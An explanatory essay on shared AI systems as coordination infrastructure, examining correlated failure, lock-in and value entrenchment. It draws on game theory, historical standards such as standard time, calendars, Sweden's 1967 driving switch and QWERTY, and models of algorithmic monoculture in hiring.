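# Shared AI systems as society's coordination infrastructure: correlated failure, lock-in and the entrenchment of values

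## What it means to coordinate through a shared AI system

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and, when it works as an agent, to carry out tasks. Each person uses the model separately, in a chat window or inside other software, while many others use the same model at the same time. Such a model, or a service that runs on one, is a shared AI system because many separate people and institutions rely on it. It also becomes coordination infrastructure, like clocks and calendars, once they use it to fit their actions to one another's.

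People who share an AI system can reach agreement more easily because they start from the same information. Someone is also more likely to notice an error in a system that everyone uses, and a single correction reaches every user. But sharing a system also means that many users can fail at the same time, they can lose the ability to leave it, and one set of values can become entrenched. How much these benefits and risks matter depends on what people are doing when they coordinate and how much of it they already do through AI.

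### Coordination problems, conventions and mediators

In a coordination problem, the best choice for each party depends on what the others choose, and all of them do better when their choices fit together. Suppose a firm in London and a firm in Chicago send each other invoices. The British write the day first and Americans write the month first, so "04/05/2026" means 4 May in London and 5 April in Chicago. Each firm has to pick a date format for these invoices. The table shows the payoffs in arbitrary units, with London's first.

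| | Chicago: day first | Chicago: month first |
|---|---|---|
| **London: day first** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **London: month first** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both firms want to use the same format, but each would prefer the one it usually uses. Once they have settled on either format, neither gains by changing alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The table contains two of these equilibria, and the firms can't tell from the payoffs which one to expect.

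Suppose the firms cannot talk, and each chooses at random. The only stable way to do that is for each firm to pick its own habit three times in five. (London is indifferent between its options only if Chicago chooses day first with a probability *q* such that 3*q* = 2(1 − *q*), so *q* = 2/5. The same reasoning holds for Chicago.) The formats then match 48% of the time, and each firm averages 1.2. Either firm would get 2 if it could announce that it was giving in.

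Two firms that need to use the same date format can sometimes coordinate through a focal point, an option that stands out enough that each expects the other to choose it. If both run accounting software that puts the month first by default, each can guess that the other will leave the setting alone. A convention is a solution that lasts because everyone expects everyone else to keep to it, like driving on the right. Conventions can also assign people different roles. On a lane too narrow for two cars, the driver who arrives first goes first. Both drivers can see who that is, so the rule works even though arriving first doesn't make a driver more deserving.

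A mediator sends each party a recommendation, and each party gains by following it so long as the others follow theirs. The standard example is a traffic light. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each would like to go first but neither wants a crash. The driver with the green light does best to go because the other will stop, and the driver with the red light does best to stop because the other will go. Fines help, but drivers follow the light mainly because of what they expect the other driver to do. The mathematician Robert Aumann described the general case in 1974 and called it correlated equilibrium. The two firms could use a coin toss, with heads meaning day first and tails meaning month first. Each firm gains by following the coin if the other does, and each averages 2.5, more than double what they got by guessing.

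The coin shows that a mediator can coordinate people without good judgment or any information about invoices, provided that they all see its signal and expect one another to act on it. The mediator doesn't have to be fair either. If it recommended month first every time, London would still follow, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. So the fact that everybody keeps following a shared system is weak evidence that it serves them all equally well.

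### Adviser, agent and go-between

An AI system can play three roles here. The simplest is that of a common adviser, which many people consult separately. If the London and Chicago firms each ask the same chatbot how to date a cross-border invoice and get the same answer, they match without having spoken, and the chatbot has served the same purpose as the coin. If it tailors the answer to where the question came from, each firm gets sensible-looking advice but the invoices still clash, so using the same system isn't enough. Identical answers also cause problems when people need to do different things, as when a route planner jams a side street by sending every driver down it.

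An AI agent acts for its user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes assistants called dots that keep working between conversations. A dot can notice a jump in an internet bill and look for a better deal, start a refund request once its user approves, watch apartment listings, or help rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event. Rearranging shifts is coordination in the full sense. Watching apartment listings raises the side-street problem again, because if thousands of dots ranked the same listings in the same way, they would send all their users after the same flat.

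An AI system can act as a go-between for parties who know it is there and want a deal. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could work. A negotiation tool might simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and test a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one. A verification system could monitor whether the parties keep to the agreement. "Structured transparency" tools would let rivals check each other for one specific threat, such as a weapons programme, without revealing everything else.

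These roles are at very different stages. People routinely ask shared systems for advice. Agents are on sale but still do little of their users' business with other people. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that paying subscribers in the United States can approve purchases proposed by OpenAI's Dots agents, but that the agents do not yet have email addresses or help in live meetings. AI payments made up less than 1% of the total on Black Friday, according to 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*. The go-between role is still mostly a proposal. Researchers have run trials of AI mediators, but 80,000 Hours found only a handful of projects building such tools, while billions of dollars are going into general-purpose agents.

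### How many people use the leading systems

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from early December. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, up from more than 900 million in February, and consumers and businesses together hold more than 100 million paid subscriptions. The weekly figure may be too high, because multiple accounts, devices and cookies can lead to double counting, as OpenAI acknowledges in a study cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

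Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). This figure can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly count, and nobody has published how many people are counted in both.

Institutions are harder to count. OpenAI said at the end of July that it had more than two million business customers (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*). Many organisations also use a model through software that they or their suppliers have built on it, and the best available measure of this use is traffic. Rijo puts the traffic through Google's interfaces for its own models at nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, more than four times the level a year earlier.

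We know less about what all these people want from the systems. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people on individual plans use ChatGPT more often over time, and for a broader range of tasks. Looking things up is a large part of this use. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with the lead of ChatGPT's consumer product, puts the volume of search-like questions at about 20% of Google's. But none of these counts separates coordination from other uses. A person who wants a birthday poem and a landlord who wants to know what rent to ask each count as one user. The figures show that an enormous number of people could take the same advice, but not how many act on it in their dealings with each other.

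### The layers that users can share

Two people may believe that they use different AI systems and still depend on the same thing further down.

Training data is the deepest layer. In United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake*, Tshilidzi Marwala describes the common practice of giving one LLM's answer to another for a second opinion. The second model tends to build on the answer instead of questioning it, and because both models learned from similar data, its agreement is not the independent check it appears to be. Marwala argues this without presenting measurements, but experiments have tested how similar different models' errors are.

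The model is the layer above the data. A bank and an insurer can offer assistants with different names and manners that both pass customers' questions to one model, so they share its errors. The provider is the company that runs the model and decides who may use it and on what terms. Its decisions reach everyone at once. On 9 October 2026, as Rijo notes, Google cut free Gemini accounts from three models to one, and gave no reason in its help pages. The next layer is the cloud, the data centres on which the models run. Competing providers can rent space in the same data centres, in which case a single power fault stops both.

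Protocols are the rules by which agents exchange messages, make offers and confirm payments. They are the layer most like the date format, because almost all of a protocol's value comes from other people using it too.

The layers matter because a user can spread the risk at one layer while it stays concentrated at another. A hospital that buys from two vendors has gained little if both vendors call the same model. If two firms run the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own machines, their systems won't all go down at once, but they will make many of the same mistakes.

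### Large models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models belong with markets and bureaucracies, which also help strangers to coordinate. On their account, these institutions work by compressing information. They take from the economist Friedrich Hayek the idea that a price sums up economic relations too complicated for anyone to survey. When a drought raises the price of flour, a baker buys less of it without needing to know about the drought. Government statistics and official categories compress a population in a similar way, and elections compress opinion. All such summaries are lossy, meaning that they leave out detail that nobody can recover from them. A large model is another lossy summary, of what people have written, drawn and filmed. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for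 a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote their own.

Leaving information out of a summary can hurt everyone who relies on it. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building up. They expect large models to have trouble with unusual cases, because a model that reproduces what is typical will be most accurate where its training data is plentiful. Reproducing what is typical could make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would. Culture could also become less uniform if people set up debates among many models with different perspectives, and Farrell and colleagues leave open which will happen.

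The paper claims that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling them up won't change this. This claim is now hard to reconcile with a product that watches a household's bills and opens refund requests. The comparison with markets still holds, though, because markets also contain many agents, such as brokers who act for their clients.

Ownership is a bigger problem for the comparison. A company can own a model outright and replace it overnight, whereas nobody owns the price of wheat, which moves whenever enough people trade differently. In this respect a proprietary model is closer to a bureaucracy than to a market. Farrell and colleagues also worry that if ownership is concentrated, the owners may keep the gains for themselves. They point out that editors, libel law, deposit insurance and securities regulators came to temper the effects of the older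 technologies, but only through sustained effort by people inside and outside those technologies.

### Three risks, and how they come apart

Correlated failure means that separate users fail on the same case, or at the same time, for the same reason. For example, if ten hospitals screen job applications with one model and the model misreads a foreign nursing diploma, all ten reject the same nurse. If each hospital used a different screening method, at least one would probably offer the nurse an interview.

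Lock-in occurs when users stay with a system because they would lose too much by leaving, even if a better one exists. In the invoice example, if the firms have settled on month first, London gets 2 and Chicago gets 3. A year-first format would give each firm 4, because computers sort it correctly, but only if both adopt it. A firm that switches alone gets 0. Two firms can agree to switch in one phone call, but a million firms cannot, so they may all keep a format that they would all prefer to leave. A network effect is the gain each user gets from others using the same system. A switching cost is the money, time, data or compatibility a user loses by moving, and it can keep people on a system even where network effects are weak.

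Value entrenchment means that a set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and hard to revise. If millions of people ask one adviser whether to move home and care for an ageing parent, and the adviser leans the same way nearly every time, after some years that leaning may become what people think, and new models will learn it from what those people write. United Nations University raises a related concern that people in Africa and Latin America, who consult models that have learned mostly from North American and European perspectives, may absorb an outsider's account of their own economies and governments.

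Correlated failure, lock-in and the entrenchment of values often occur together, and lock-in makes the other two worse, but each can occur alone. If a translation service goes down for all its users at once and they switch to a competitor within minutes, that is correlated failure without lock-in. An industry can be locked into a clumsy invoice format for decades even if the format never fails and doesn't affect anyone's values. An AI adviser could be accurate on every question of fact, never have an outage and be easy to cancel, yet still narrow its users' ideas of a good life. Switching to another adviser may not help them much if it learned from the same text and has the same leanings.

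For the same reason, a remedy for one risk may do nothing for another. A backup model from a second provider protects a hospital against an outage at the first, but it may produce the same judgments if the two models have much in common.

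## What clocks, calendars and keyboards show about lock-in

People got stuck with shared systems long before computers, and economists have argued since the 1980s about how this happens and how much harm it does. In their models, users can end up with the worse of two systems even if each of them chose sensibly. It takes historical evidence to tell whether this happens often, and the evidence for the most famous example is weaker than its fame suggests.

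### How a small lead becomes permanent

The best-known model comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who circulated it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Users arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also gains value with every user who adopts it, because people learn how to improve it or because there are more users to exchange things with.

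Suppose that a user's own preference is worth 10 and that each earlier adopter adds 0.5. If *a* people have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets 10 + 0.5*b* from B and 0.5*a* from A. That person will choose A only if 0.5*a* is larger than 10 + 0.5*b*, which means that A must be more than 20 adopters ahead. The general rule is:

lead needed = strength of preference ÷ value added per adopter = 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20

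Until one side has that lead, each user chooses the technology they prefer. A's lead grows by one when someone who prefers A arrives and shrinks by one when someone who prefers B does. Eventually chance puts one technology 21 ahead. This takes 441 adopters on average (the square of 21), and A and B are equally likely to win. Once that happens, both kinds of user choose the leader, so its lead keeps growing. If the users who prefer A cared twice as much about their preference, they would keep choosing A until B was more than 40 ahead, and A would win about two times in three.

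The better technology does not always win. Suppose users with the same tastes choose in turn between two technologies, A and B. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.5 with each adopter, while B is worth 8 at first and gains 1. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later user picks A too. After a hundred adopters, A is worth 60. B would have been worth 108 with as many adopters, but it is still worth 8 because nobody chose it.

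Policy works only if it comes early. In the first example, when A is 21 ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to make B's admirers choose B again. When A is 200 ahead, the subsidy must be more than 90. Arthur adds that a subsidy big enough to work may swing the whole market to B, so a government that wants to keep both technologies in use has very little room for error.

Arthur's model assumes that users can't wait to see which technology wins, and that nobody owns either one, so nobody can cut its price to get ahead. If users try to guess what later users will choose, Arthur finds that lock-in can get worse, since a technology may win just because people expect it to. Lock-in also requires the technologies to keep improving as more people adopt them. If both stopped improving after their fifteenth adopter, popularity could never add more than 7.5 to a technology's value, too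 little to overcome a preference worth 10, and A and B would share the market permanently. Some technologies get worse with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, costs more once the best dam sites are taken.

### Why users may not move together

Arthur's users choose only once. People who already share a standard face a different problem when a better one comes along, because they have to switch together. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, finds that an industry can get trapped in the old standard when firms are unsure what the others want. This can't happen if all the firms want to switch and know that the others do too. The last firm would follow the others, the second-to-last knows this and would follow too, and so on back to the first firm, which can safely start.

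In the earlier example of the two invoicing firms, London gets 2 and Chicago gets 3 from the month-first format, and each would get 4 if both used the year-first one. Suppose that a switch is hard to undo and that neither firm knows whether the other's software can handle the new format. If London switches first, it gets 4 if Chicago follows and 0 if Chicago doesn't, so it should switch only if it thinks the chance that Chicago will follow is better than one in two. Chicago gets more from the current format, so it needs a better than three-in-four chance that London will follow. If each firm puts the chance at 40%, neither switches, even if both have software that can handle the new format. Economists call this excess inertia. A phone call may not solve it if one firm is lukewarm about switching, because that firm has a reason to sound discouraging.

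*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) points out that when change is gradual, the earliest to switch suffer most from incompatibility, since hardly anyone else is using the new standard yet. Change can also come too fast, because new users may rush to a new standard and strand the old one's users, a harm the newcomers have no reason to consider. A company can also deliberately create the kind of lead that arises by luck in Arthur's model, using a temporary price cut to keep a competitor out permanently.

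### What converters do

A converter lets users of one standard deal with users of another, as a plug adapter does. If a converter in Arthur's model preserves half the value of being connected, each user of the rival technology is worth 0.25 to you instead of nothing. Being on the bigger side then matters half as much, and the lead needed for lock-in doubles from 20 to 40. With a converter that preserves 90% of the value, the lead has to pass 200. With a perfect converter, being on the bigger side no longer matters, so it can't cause lock-in.

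So converters weaken lock-in, but Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, find that they can also make matters worse. Suppose a hundred people all use A, although 20 of them would prefer B. With the same values as before, the 80 who like A get 60 each and the other 20 get 50. Then someone offers a converter that preserves 85% of the value of a connection. The 20 move to B and get 54 each, a gain of 80 in total. But the 80 now deal with them through an imperfect converter and get only 58.5 each, a loss of 120 in total, so the group as a whole is worse off.

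Farrell and Saloner also find that if a single firm supplies one of the technologies, it may have an incentive to make conversion costly. Someone who can build a converter therefore also needs permission to build it.

### Standard time in the United States, 1883

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to reach compatibility. Users can choose separately until one standard wins, negotiate in a committee, follow a leader, or use converters or several systems at once. Real changes of standard tend to combine these, and the American railways' adoption of standard time in 1883 combined at least three.

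Bartky (1989), in *The Adoption of Standard Time*, rejects the usual story that the railways adopted standard time to end the chaos in their timetables. A railway needed one time along its own line, and any time would do. Dispatchers kept trains apart by telegraph, so the clocks of other companies hardly mattered for safety either. Neighbouring lines had also converged a good deal on common times on their own. Just before the change, 208 of 316 railways ran on the local time of one of eight cities.

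Scientists wanted uniform time more than the railways did, because they needed to make simultaneous observations in distant places. The railways acted because of the prospect of legislation. Connecticut had made New York City's time its legal standard in 1881, and a bill for a national standard reached the floor of the House of Representatives the next year. William F. Allen, secretary of a group of railway managers called the General Time Convention, urged them to settle the matter before politicians did. His plan reduced 49 railway times to five, each an exact hour from the next, and cut the number of places where different times met from nearly 300 to about 40. It used the Greenwich meridian, so no American city had to accept a rival's time.

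In August 1883 Allen wrote to 570 railways and asked each for a decision. The north-eastern lines said they would change only if Boston did, and astronomers at Harvard persuaded the city. A conditional promise like this lets a railway commit without having to go first. The change came at noon on Sunday 18 November, and by the following April, 78 of the 100 principal American cities had joined.

Switching to standard time caused very little expense or disruption. It meant printing circulars and resetting clocks, and the Louisville & Nashville Railroad stopped every train for 18 minutes. New Yorkers set their clocks back four minutes and Chicagoans nine.

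People resisted where the change was larger, near the edges of the new zones, where clock time would be furthest from the sun. Some of these places kept two times until Congress legislated in 1918. Bartky argues from this pattern that people were not resisting the power of the railways or defending tradition, since clergy in Chicago and New York did not complain. The pattern also fits Arthur's rule, because someone whose clock shifts by half an hour needs more persuasion to join the majority than someone whose clock shifts by four minutes.

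### Two calendars

The Gregorian calendar was a better standard than the Julian one it replaced, but it took more than three centuries to spread across Europe. The Julian year is about 11 minutes too long, and by the sixteenth century the error had grown to ten days. Pope Gregory XIII ordered a correction in 1582, and in Spain, Portugal, Poland and most of Italy, 15 October followed 4 October that year. Protestant and Orthodox states did not accept the pope's authority, and most of the Protestant German states kept the Julian calendar until 1700, Britain until 1752, Russia until 1918 and Greece until 1923.

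The pope could coordinate Catholics because they expected one another to obey. For the same reason, Protestants saw adopting his new calendar as a sign of allegiance to him. Queen Elizabeth's advisers favoured the reform in the 1580s, but her bishops opposed it, and England kept a different calendar from much of the continent for another 170 years. In Augsburg, where Catholics and Protestants lived side by side, the new calendar set off a riot in 1584.

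The two calendars coexisted for so long partly because dates were easy to convert. A merchant in London writing to Amsterdam could put both dates on the letter. This made the lack of a common standard bearable and removed much of the pressure to adopt one.

Switching from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar caused a lot of legal and clerical work. When Britain dropped 11 days in September 1752, Parliament had to specify that rents, debts and the age of majority would still run for their full number of days. Sweden tried to change gradually and failed. In 1700 it planned to omit every leap day until 1740, which would have put it out of step with both calendars for forty years. It omitted that year's leap day but, distracted by war, failed to omit the next two. In 1712 it added a 30 February to return to the Julian calendar, and in 1753 it switched to the Gregorian calendar all at once.

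France tried a more radical reform in October 1793, when the revolutionary National Convention introduced a calendar of twelve 30-day months, with a few extra days at the end of the year. Each month had three ten-day weeks with no Sunday, so workers had one day of rest in ten instead of one in seven. For a few months in 1794 and 1795 the law also required clocks with ten hours in the day, and clockmakers sold dials that showed both systems. The government could order the change, but France's neighbours kept the old calendar, the Church still observed Sundays, and many French people went on resting every seventh day. Napoleon restored the Gregorian calendar on 1 January 1806.

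The same revolutionaries introduced the metric system, which most of the world eventually adopted after some setbacks. A likely reason for the difference is that French weights and measures had varied from town to town, so the metre had no common standard to displace, whereas the republican calendar had to replace one that nearly everyone in western Europe already shared.

### Sweden changes sides, 1967

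Arthur's opening example is driving. Cars arrive on an island where nobody cares which side to drive on, and after some early confusion everyone ends up on one side. Sweden had ended up on the left, while Norway, Finland and eventually all of mainland Europe drove on the right. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by Baldwin, an American highway official, describes how Sweden switched to the right.

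Sweden took decades to decide to switch to driving on the right. The first bill went to parliament in the 1920s, and in a 1955 referendum 83% of voters wanted to stay on the left. Parliament voted for the change in 1963 anyway, by almost six to one, because traffic across the borders was growing fast. Two months after the change, 57% of Swedes approved of it and 20% were against. The shift in opinion could be mere resignation, as Baldwin says. The theory also predicts it, because once everyone drives on the right, even people who preferred the left don't want to go back alone.

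A national commission ran Sweden's switch to driving on the right, with about four years to prepare. Workers altered about 800 traffic signals and put up or replaced about 220,000 signs. They painted the new road markings in white next to the old yellow ones, and drivers were told to ignore the white until the switch. Bus companies bought 1,500 buses with doors on both sides. But no converter could let some drivers keep left while others kept right on the same road, and the planners found that drivers who practised on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes. So everyone changed at once, at five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967. In most of the country, driving stopped for only five hours.

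The switch cost over 600 million kronor, then about $120 million, or $15 for each of Sweden's 8 million people. A special tax on vehicles paid for nearly all of it. Estimates for earlier dates were far lower, at 16 million kronor for 1943, 27 million for 1946 and 215 million for 1959. Inflation must account for some of the rise, and some of the money went on buses and paving that Sweden would have needed anyway. But neither changes the main lesson, which is that a standard gets more expensive to leave as people build more things around it, even if the reasons to leave are getting stronger too.

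The accidents that many people feared did not happen. Popular Science reports 1,077 road deaths in 1967, against 1,313 in 1965. The number later crept back up, and Sweden had also lowered its speed limits when it switched sides, so the dip is little evidence of which side is safer.

Sweden is the clearest example among these of both lock-in and escape from it. To escape, the Swedes needed a government that could bind everyone, a single date for the change and a way to share the cost.

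### The keyboard dispute

No government chose the layout of the typewriter keyboard, which makes it a better test of what markets do when left alone. David (1985) argues in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the market failed. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years improving his typewriter, rearranging the keys by trial and error so that the metal bars carrying the letters would jam less often. In 1873 Remington's mechanics finished the layout, whose top row begins with the letters QWERTY. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rival makers soon had designs with no such bars and a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main rivals all began to offer QWERTY.

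David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which teachers developed on Remington's QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most offices had, so each new QWERTY typist made it cheaper for the next office to choose QWERTY. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but trained typists couldn't easily relearn, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. In David's view, the industry had settled too early on the wrong system.

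His main evidence that it was the wrong one was a keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. Dvorak typists held most of the speed records, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently found that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990), retold for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis judged the Navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard to be poor. In it, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards and improved by 75%, while 18 others took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured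 gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboards himself, Dvorak ran the Navy experiment and owned the patent on the keyboard.

Strong's own test, for the US government in the 1950s, had the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Studies of hand and finger movements find differences of only a few per cent between the two layouts.

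Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the history. Newspapers of 1888 and 1889 are full of typing contests between different machines, whereas David's readers often picture a market that never gave other keyboards a chance. This evidence helps Liebowitz and Margolis less than they think, because it hardly shows that QWERTY won on speed. One champion, Thomas Osborne, typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout and later disappeared. Frank McGurrin won a five-minute dictation contest on a QWERTY Remington at about 96 words a minute, though the two tests were probably too different for a fair comparison.

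Strong's experiment is also limited because it tested whether employers should retrain typists who already know QWERTY. If they shouldn't, the reason could be that Dvorak is no better, or that typists would lose too much of the benefit of years of practice. The second reason is what lock-in means. Finding out which layout is better in itself would require training beginners. Dvorak himself did this, but his studies compared children of different ages in different schools.

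In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replies to critics mostly by arguing about the burden of proof. They had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists wouldn't switch to the Dvorak keyboard if it were better. David calls this circular, because what pays for one company, given what has already happened, can differ from what would have been best for everyone. Where network effects are strong, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best system to win, so he thinks people who believe it did should have to show it. He also denies that much depends on the keyboard, because history can decide which standard wins even if the alternatives are equally good.

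In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) still blame David's article for two common misconceptions. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 paper by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for groups that stayed with an inferior product in laboratory experiments and found none. That counts against the idea that people get trapped easily, although laboratory players don't have years of practice to lose.

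Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about Dvorak's keyboard. If QWERTY is worse, it is probably not much worse. David is right that QWERTY's survival doesn't prove it efficient, and his account of how it spread is plausible whichever layout is faster. So the keyboard is good evidence that a standard can outlive its original purpose by a century, though it only weakly supports the claim that this does much harm. Anyone who thinks that society will be locked into a bad AI system has to argue separately that the system will be bad.

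### Where an AI system differs from a clock

A clock gives people the time but no advice on how to use it, and nobody's opinions changed when Boston put its clocks back by 16 minutes. An AI system does give advice, so people who can't leave it may also be stuck with its leanings. The French republican calendar is the closest parallel among the older standards, because the Convention meant it to loosen the Church's hold on daily life. But everyone could see that Sunday had gone, while it is much harder to notice that an adviser tends to favour one answer. People can also ask an AI system whether they should switch to a competitor, and its owner has a stake in the reply.

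Arthur's theory assumes that users keep the version they chose and that nobody controls the technology. Neither is true of an AI system that its owner can replace overnight. Sweden took four years to change one rule for 8 million people, whereas the owner of a popular AI system could change its behaviour for a billion people in an afternoon. Users wouldn't have to wait for one another to switch, but they have no vote and can't keep the old version even if they prefer it. An open-weight model is more like a clock, because a copy on your own machine stays as it is until you replace it.

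AI systems can also learn from their users, if the owner trains new versions on what people do with the old ones. This is a strong form of "learning by using" in Arthur's model, where each adopter makes the technology better for the next. Whether it leads to lock-in depends on how soon the improvement levels off. If the hundred-millionth user adds almost nothing, a smaller competitor can get nearly as good and the two can share the market. Lock-in also depends on what people use the system for, because network effects are strong for agents that deal with one another but almost absent for tasks like writing a poem.

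Unlike a clock, calendar or keyboard, an AI system can translate, and this may be the difference that helps users most. It can turn one company's file format into another's, or rewrite instructions that someone wrote for a different system. QWERTY lasted because the hardest part of switching was retraining typists, and software that adapts to each person's habits could remove much of that retraining. Translation has limits, since no translator can tell from "04/05/2026" alone whether the sender meant April or May. Still, if AI can preserve 90% of the value of a connection between two standards, then with the numbers above, the leading standard needs an advantage of 200 users instead of 20 before it takes the whole market.

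Translation between AI systems themselves is less certain, because the company people want to leave may control the records a new system would need. Farrell and Saloner expect a sole supplier in that position to make conversion costly.

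## Mathematical models of many deciders using one algorithm

Even people who can leave a shared system at any time may fail together while they use it. Suppose five checkers inspect the same aircraft parts, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five repeat the verdict of one AI model, the chance is one in ten. Now suppose that their verdicts always match in 20% of cases, perhaps because they trained on the same misleading manual, and are independent in the rest. The chance is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.00001, or about one in fifty.

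| | All five miss a fault | Three or more miss it | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| **As one in 20% of cases** | 2% | 2.7% | 35% |
| **One shared model** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each checker misses one fault in ten in every row, so testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal any difference between the rows. Yet an overlap of 20% makes a joint miss 2,000 times as likely, and adding more checkers hardly helps. If ten checkers were independent, one fault in ten billion would get past all ten, but with the 20% overlap, one in fifty still would.

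If several checkers inspect the same plane and one alarm is enough to ground it, it is extremely valuable for their errors to be independent. If each checker works for a different airline, sharing a model doesn't change how many faults the airlines miss on average, but they will tend to miss the same kinds of faults.

The middle column shows what happens if the checkers vote. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem holds that if voters are right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. But the voters must err independently, as *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, points out. Independent advisers often disagree. Five who are each right 90% of the time will be split on 41% of yes-or-no questions, although the majority will be right on 99%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026)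 proves that if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to be split than to have a correct majority. Five people who repeat one model's answer never disagree, so they can look more reliable than an independent panel that is much better.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture means that many deciders use the same algorithm, or algorithms that behave alike. In a polyculture, they use different algorithms. The terms come from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times, and even if it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. This differs from the farming comparison, which suggests that monoculture improves decisions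 in normal times but risks an occasional disaster.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A randomly chosen firm hires first, and the other hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list. Each firm can use either its own manager's ranking or an algorithm's. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2,000, 1,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Managers put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. With a standard model of ranking errors (the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it has in the wrong order), a firm can expect these gains:

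| | Other firm uses its manager | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Own manager** | 1,241 | 1,230 |
| **Algorithm** | 1,272 | 1,233 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1,233, but would have got 1,241 if both had kept their managers.

The loss comes from the second firm's choice. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the second candidate on the list, because the first has already been hired. If it used its own manager's list instead, it would usually get that list's first choice, which reflects an independent judgment. A firm that adopts the algorithm also harms its competitor, because it chooses more accurately and leaves weaker candidates behind, and it has no reason to take that harm into account. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road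 makes every driver's journey slower.

The theorem needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second name on the same list. The other condition is that the firm that chooses second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the managers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them worse off in total.

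The proof uses the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well by adopting it or keeping its manager. At that level, both firms do worse with the algorithm than they would if both kept their managers, because a firm with a manager does worse against a rival with the algorithm than against a rival with a manager. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, both firms will prefer to adopt it, but the extra accuracy is too small to make up for that loss.

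The harm in this example is small, and it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm does so more often, both firms do better using it than relying on their managers. With the numbers in the table, the firms' combined gain is highest when only one uses the algorithm.

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also modest. In one case with three candidates, hiring is about 4% worse, and in another with three firms, each firm's payoff is 0.551 instead of 0.552. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than it brings in, they can construct cases where the shared algorithm produces a loss even though the best possible outcome is a gain.

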